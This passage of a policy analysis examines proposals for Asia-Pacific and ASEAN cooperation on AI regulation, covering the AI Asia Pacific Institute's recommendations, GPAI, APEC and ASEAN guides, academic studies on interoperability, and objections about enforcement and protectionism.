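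Part of the tension arises because "the region" can mean either the Asia-Pacific or ASEAN. The institute surveys the whole Asia-Pacific, while Forbes's statements in 2026 are mostly about ASEAN, which does not include China. If only ASEAN governments coordinate their rules, they can treat China as an outside power. But ASEAN also excludes Japan, South Korea and Australia, whose regulators have much of the expertise that its smaller members lack.

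ASEAN governments will probably have to settle the question soon. At the ASEAN-China summit in November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, backed practical cooperation on AI, according to CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China* (2026). Shah (2026), in *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China*, reports that China has proposed making 2027 a year of ASEAN-China AI cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that relying too much on China could weaken ASEAN in a crisis, for example in the South China Sea, but it looked for ways to manage digital collaboration with China rather than end it.

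One workable answer is to coordinate with China on technical formats but not on content. A shared format for hidden labels would let a user's software detect that AI had made a picture, without restricting what the picture could show. But a government that wants AI to reflect Southeast Asian values could hardly adopt China's requirement that generative AI reflect China's core values. If ASEAN copied China's label format unchanged, even that could add to dependence on China, because Chinese suppliers would already comply while American and European ones would have to adapt their products. A format that also met the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content would spread the work of adapting more evenly.

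## How the proposed cooperation would work, and what independent studies show

Governments could sign an agreement on a shared format for labels. The institute's own proposals are broader and vaguer. It has given reasons for governments to cooperate, and in 2023 it made four recommendations, but these texts contain no draft agreement.

### The argument in steps

The institute doesn't set out its reasoning formally, but two of its publications supply three premises and a conclusion:

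1. AI crosses borders. The announcement for AI Asia Pacific Institute's *Season 4* (2022), a podcast series on collaboration in the region, calls AI "transnational and borderless".
2. Countries differ in their capacity to regulate. In its 2023 survey, the AI Asia Pacific Institute suggested that developed countries may regulate first, which makes it more important for countries to exchange knowledge.
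3. Small, open economies depend on AI systems from abroad, as the Australian government said of itself in a passage the survey quotes.
4. Therefore, governments in the region must work together on their regulatory frameworks.

AI's reach across borders justifies cooperation on some harms much more than on others. If someone abroad makes a deepfake of a Malaysian politician and posts it on a platform based in a third country, Malaysian police need help from two foreign governments. The Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment* lists deepfakes among the problems that no country can manage alone, along with regulatory arbitrage, in which companies pick the country with the most convenient rules. But when a hospital in Hanoi uses AI to read X-rays, the patients, doctors and health regulator are all in Vietnam. Calling AI "borderless" is also an overstatement,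 since the US government cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Differences in capacity are a reason to share knowledge, which is cheap and needs no treaty. A regulator in Phnom Penh can already read Singapore's frameworks for free, but it still needs money for staff who can check whether a company's test results are sound.

A country that depends on foreign AI systems has a reason to align its rules with those of its suppliers' main markets, which may be on another continent. Australia gets much of its most advanced AI from American companies. Matching Indonesia's rules would do little to secure that supply, unless the two countries and their neighbours together made up a market large enough for those companies to adapt to. The case for *regional* cooperation therefore also depends on governments in the region having unusually similar needs or being able to bargain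 better together. Forbes came closest to arguing this in 2026, remarking that Southeast Asian governments see cooperation as a way to be stronger collectively.

### The four recommendations of 2023

The 2023 survey ends with advice to governments. They should involve companies, academics and civil society in rule-making, for example by funding research on AI ethics. To maintain public trust, they should consult on draft rules, state their aims clearly and monitor compliance. They should also join international forums and follow what other jurisdictions do. They should keep revising regulation as the technology changes, and one tool for this is the regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a new system under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

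Only the survey's advice on international forums requires more than one government, and that advice lacks detail. Its example of a forum is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that did not include Thailand. Thailand's digital ministry would find no guidance on which Thai body should take part, which foreign tests or certificates Thailand should accept, or who would pay for poorer countries to check them.

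AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, is a candidate for mutual recognition. The institute praises it because outside developers can help improve the code, but doesn't suggest that other countries accept the results. Before accepting them, regulators would have to agree on which tests count, who may run them and what happens when a system that passed later causes harm. A foreign regulator would also have to decide how far to trust a company's report on its own product.

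The recommendations are also loose enough that a minister could cite the survey to support either a strong regulator or none. The institute wants a clear system for monitoring compliance and assigning responsibility, yet it lists self-regulation among the ways to keep rules flexible.

### The Manila talks of September 2024

Forbes gave a talk titled *The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean* (2024) at an Asian Development Bank event in Manila. The public listing has a title and a date but no summary, so it does not show whether Forbes filled in the missing details. The programme, *Digital x ADB 2024* (Asian Development Bank, 2024), lists the talk in a session on AI infrastructure and skills.

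Peter Brimble was the institute's speaker in the next session, on ethics and governance. In *Building Responsible AI Ecosystems in the Asia Pacific Region*, Brimble (2024) called for the region to develop standardised practices, share research and harmonise data protection laws. Harmonised data protection would be hard law, and it goes further than any of the four recommendations. Vietnam, for instance, might have to accept "legitimate interest" as a ground for processing personal data, or other countries might have to give it up.

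Brimble also proposed "AI Technical Assistance Facilities" to help countries build institutions and regulations. The slides don't name a funder, but their audience, the Asian Development Bank, may be the intended one, since it already pays for technical assistance in its poorer member countries. The institute gives no clearer indication of who would pay. The proposal is Brimble's, though Forbes may well agree with it.

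### What GPAI, APEC and ASEAN can do

Governments could work through existing bodies. Besides GPAI, the obvious ones are ASEAN and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies on both sides of the Pacific. Membership among the thirteen countries the institute surveyed varies greatly from one body to another.

| Body | Surveyed countries that belong | What it can produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
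| GPAI | 5 (Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea) | Research and shared principles |
| APEC | 12 (all except Cambodia) | Voluntary commitments and certification schemes |
| ASEAN | 8 (the Southeast Asian ones) | Guidelines, and treaties for members that ratify them |

GPAI has changed since the institute recommended it. In July 2024 it combined with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in a single partnership that kept GPAI's name. Singapore was then the only ASEAN member, so for now GPAI suits Australia or Japan much better than Vietnam. More ASEAN countries may join, since Indonesia and Thailand have begun the process of joining the OECD, according to *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

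APEC has the widest membership, and it already has a form of mutual recognition for privacy. Under its Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an approved body certifies that a company handles personal data to a common standard. Singapore, for example, lets businesses send personal data to a certified company abroad. A similar certificate for AI would be a practical form of interoperability. But only nine of APEC's 21 economies joined the privacy scheme, and China was not among them.

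ASEAN has done the most on AI specifically. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) advises organisations to assess a system's risk and then choose how closely people should control it. With a "human in the loop", the AI only advises and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", the AI acts alone. A hospital might choose the first for diagnosis, and a shop the last for product recommendations.

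ASEAN's (2025) supplement on generative AI includes policy recommendations on incident reporting, testing and assurance. These areas suit cooperation because the benefits are easy to see. If a chatbot in Manila gives users dangerous medical advice, a regulator in Kuala Lumpur would want to know before the same product reaches Malaysian patients.

In its Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which is for governments, ASEAN (2025) aims to fit responsible AI to each country's needs while aligning national efforts with regional digital commitments. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* treats the guide and the roadmap as steps towards a common policy framework that countries at different stages of development can use. The ASEAN Magazine reports that ASEAN was forming a Working Group on AI Governance, which could be the body that carries out the cooperation.

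Two developments could strengthen this work. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, and Goh (2026), in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, reports that the country will seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance and deepen arrangements for cross-border data flows. ASEAN governments were also due to sign the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in November 2026, according to *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (2026), an article on the website of NTU, a Singapore university. The treaty, which unifies rules for digital trade and e-commerce, would give ASEAN a binding text to build on, though not a common AI law.

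### Similar aims, different tools

Cooperation should be easier if governments already want the same things, and *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) offers some evidence that they do. This is the Cambridge analysis that also found regional bodies rejecting a choice between two camps. It covers 327 documents: 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. The researchers used a large language model to help sort the text into themes, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

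All four bodies shared ten priorities, including education and skills, work, gender equality and international cooperation, but they favoured different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC documents recommend sandboxes and pilot schemes, while ASEAN's guide tells organisations that deploy AI to have safeguards. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different arrangements can achieve similar outcomes. They conclude that countries can make their rules interoperable without adopting a single model. If they are right, much of the divergence between national laws since 2023 need not prevent cooperation.

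Their counts are less encouraging. Regional cooperation was the most frequent theme in both APEC's documents, with 53 mentions, and ASEAN's, with 52. Regulation of AI and technology had 14 mentions in ASEAN's documents and wasn't among APEC's top fifteen themes, so much of the discussion of cooperation seems to be about something other than regulation.

The bigger problem is that documents show stated policy, not results. Turobov and colleagues write that the four approaches to bias lead to the same safety outcome, but they didn't measure outcomes. To find out whether testing lending software in a sandbox is equivalent to following ASEAN's guide, someone would have to compare how banks using each approach treated similar borrowers. Turobov and colleagues also write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards and disclosure, although the guide they quote is voluntary.

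Their contrast on data policy is also doubtful. They say that APEC favours letting data flow across borders while ASEAN favours protecting it, and that no single framework could combine the two. But the ASEAN passage they quote is about language models that suit local cultures, not about keeping data at home. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and Singapore wants ASEAN to make data flows easier. The gap is probably smaller than the study suggests, which would make cooperation easier.

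### Interoperability in four countries

In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a 2025 study for the United Nations University, Chin, Raho and colleagues compared the national frameworks of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom in three fields: self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. For each country they examined seven components, including the regulators, binding measures, technical standards and main risks.

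They found that fragmented regulation, weak global coordination and the limited role of poorer countries in defining interoperability all hold it back. They also warn that a shared vocabulary isn't enough, because terms such as "privacy" mean different things in different legal systems. That is a problem for any plan that starts with common principles, including the universal ethical guidelines Forbes called for in the article for Qlik.

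They propose structured disclosure. A South Korean company that sold tutoring software to Singapore's schools would use a standard form to describe how it designed, built and tested the product. Singapore's education ministry would then judge that information by its own principles. The two countries wouldn't need to agree on what privacy means, but the ministry would still need people who could tell a good disclosure from a misleading one. Chin and colleagues recommend "Ethical Self-Certification Reports", which are cheap but rely on the company's honesty.

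For self-driving vehicles they go further and recommend more standardised rules on liability, meaning who pays after a crash. This is harmonisation, and it shows that the best form of cooperation can vary by subject. The party responsible for a car shouldn't change when it crosses from Malaysia into Singapore, whereas schools in the two countries can easily use different tutoring rules.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that has developed driver-assistance software, funded the study, and a Chinese government-affiliated research academy led the work on China. The findings may still be right, but companies that sell abroad gain from compatible rules, and readers will need another source for a critical assessment of Chinese enforcement. The United Nations University also recommends the UN as the main forum for AI ethics, and as a UN body it has an interest in that choice. For the institute's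 purposes, the choice of countries is a more serious limit. China, South Korea and Singapore all have capable regulators, so the comparison can't show whether structured disclosure would work in Cambodia or Laos.

### Enforcement, protectionism and weak standards

The most common objection to relying on ASEAN is that it can't make anyone comply. CSIS points out that its AI guides are voluntary, have no enforcement mechanism and don't override national law. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* also notes that ASEAN has limited enforcement powers and that its members are taking different paths. In *Advancing Responsible AI*, from ASEAN's business advisory council, a speaker replies that the region needs no supranational authority, only "time-bound, value-driven alignment built through dialogue, not mandates". Turobov and colleagues argue that building regulators'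 skills is a way to enforce rules, with help from peers replacing penalties. Both replies work for a government that is willing to comply but lacks expertise, but not for one that is unwilling.

ASEAN would not need to enforce rules itself if its members did. Chin and colleagues note that governments can make a voluntary technical standard legally binding by citing it in legislation. Vietnam could write an ASEAN test for high-risk systems into the rules under its new AI law, and Vietnamese regulators would then enforce it. Singapore could keep the same test voluntary, and the two countries could still interpret each other's results.

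Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) instead proposes a binding agreement, citing ASEAN's 2002 treaty on smoke haze from forest fires as a precedent. The haze treaty shows that members can sign an agreement on a cross-border problem, but its record is discouraging. Indonesia, the source of much of the haze, didn't ratify it until 2014, and severe haze returned the following year. The treaty has no penalties for members that don't comply. An AI treaty on the same model would be legally binding but might change little.

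Governments also protect their own markets. A ministry that wants local AI companies to grow has a reason to reject foreign test reports, since a second round of testing slows down foreign competitors. In its 2023 survey, the institute partly addresses this by arguing that governments shouldn't apply rules unequally across AI systems. Governments could still subsidise local developers, as Forbes and Maughan's call for investment in domestic AI would allow, while holding foreign and local systems to the same tests. The digital economy treaty is better evidence that protectionism has limits, because governments that cared only about shielding local firms would have had little reason to negotiate it. But trade negotiators can exchange concessions across many products, which a regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign safety test can't do.

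There is little sign so far to support the last objection, that voluntary rules start a race to the weakest standard as companies move to wherever the demands are lowest. South Korea and Vietnam have passed binding laws since 2023, although Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails. Companies also gain less from moving than it might seem, because a country can apply its law to anyone who sells there. South Korea's act, for instance, covers foreign providers.

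The worry is more serious for mutual recognition than for voluntary rules. If Thailand accepts test reports from every ASEAN member, developers will go to the most lenient laboratory, and Thailand's standard will fall to that laboratory's level. The usual safeguards are a minimum standard for laboratories, spot checks and a right to stop accepting reports from a laboratory that performs badly. All of these cost money and need specialists. Whether recognition raised or lowered standards would therefore depend largely on who acts and who pays, which the institute's recommendations leave out.

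### A centre for Asia's middle powers

Seth Hays, a lawyer who runs the consultancy APAC GATES in Taipei, made a more specific proposal in July 2023. Hays (2023) wanted a centre of excellence that would bring all discussion of AI governance across Asia into one forum. It would examine and develop regulations that complement each country's own, share good practice and find points of consensus. It would also help people outside the EU, the United States and China to be heard. The institute cited Hays's article in the endnotes of its 2023 survey but didn't take up the idea.

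Hays and the institute want much the same kind of cooperation, but Hays also says who would organise it. A permanent centre could employ the specialists that smaller governments lack and check test reports for several countries at once. That would be cheaper than asking Cambodia, Laos and Brunei each to build a laboratory. Hays is also clearer than the institute about China's place. Because Hays focuses on middle powers, China would be one of the powers the centre was meant to balance.

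A centre would still need a budget, a host and governments' trust in its judgement. It would have no more power than ASEAN to make governments comply. ASEAN's working group has the advantage that its governments already belong to ASEAN, but it leaves out Japan, South Korea and Australia. As a compromise, the working group could choose the tests, and those three countries could help pay for a joint laboratory. The money could go through Brimble's technical assistance facilities.
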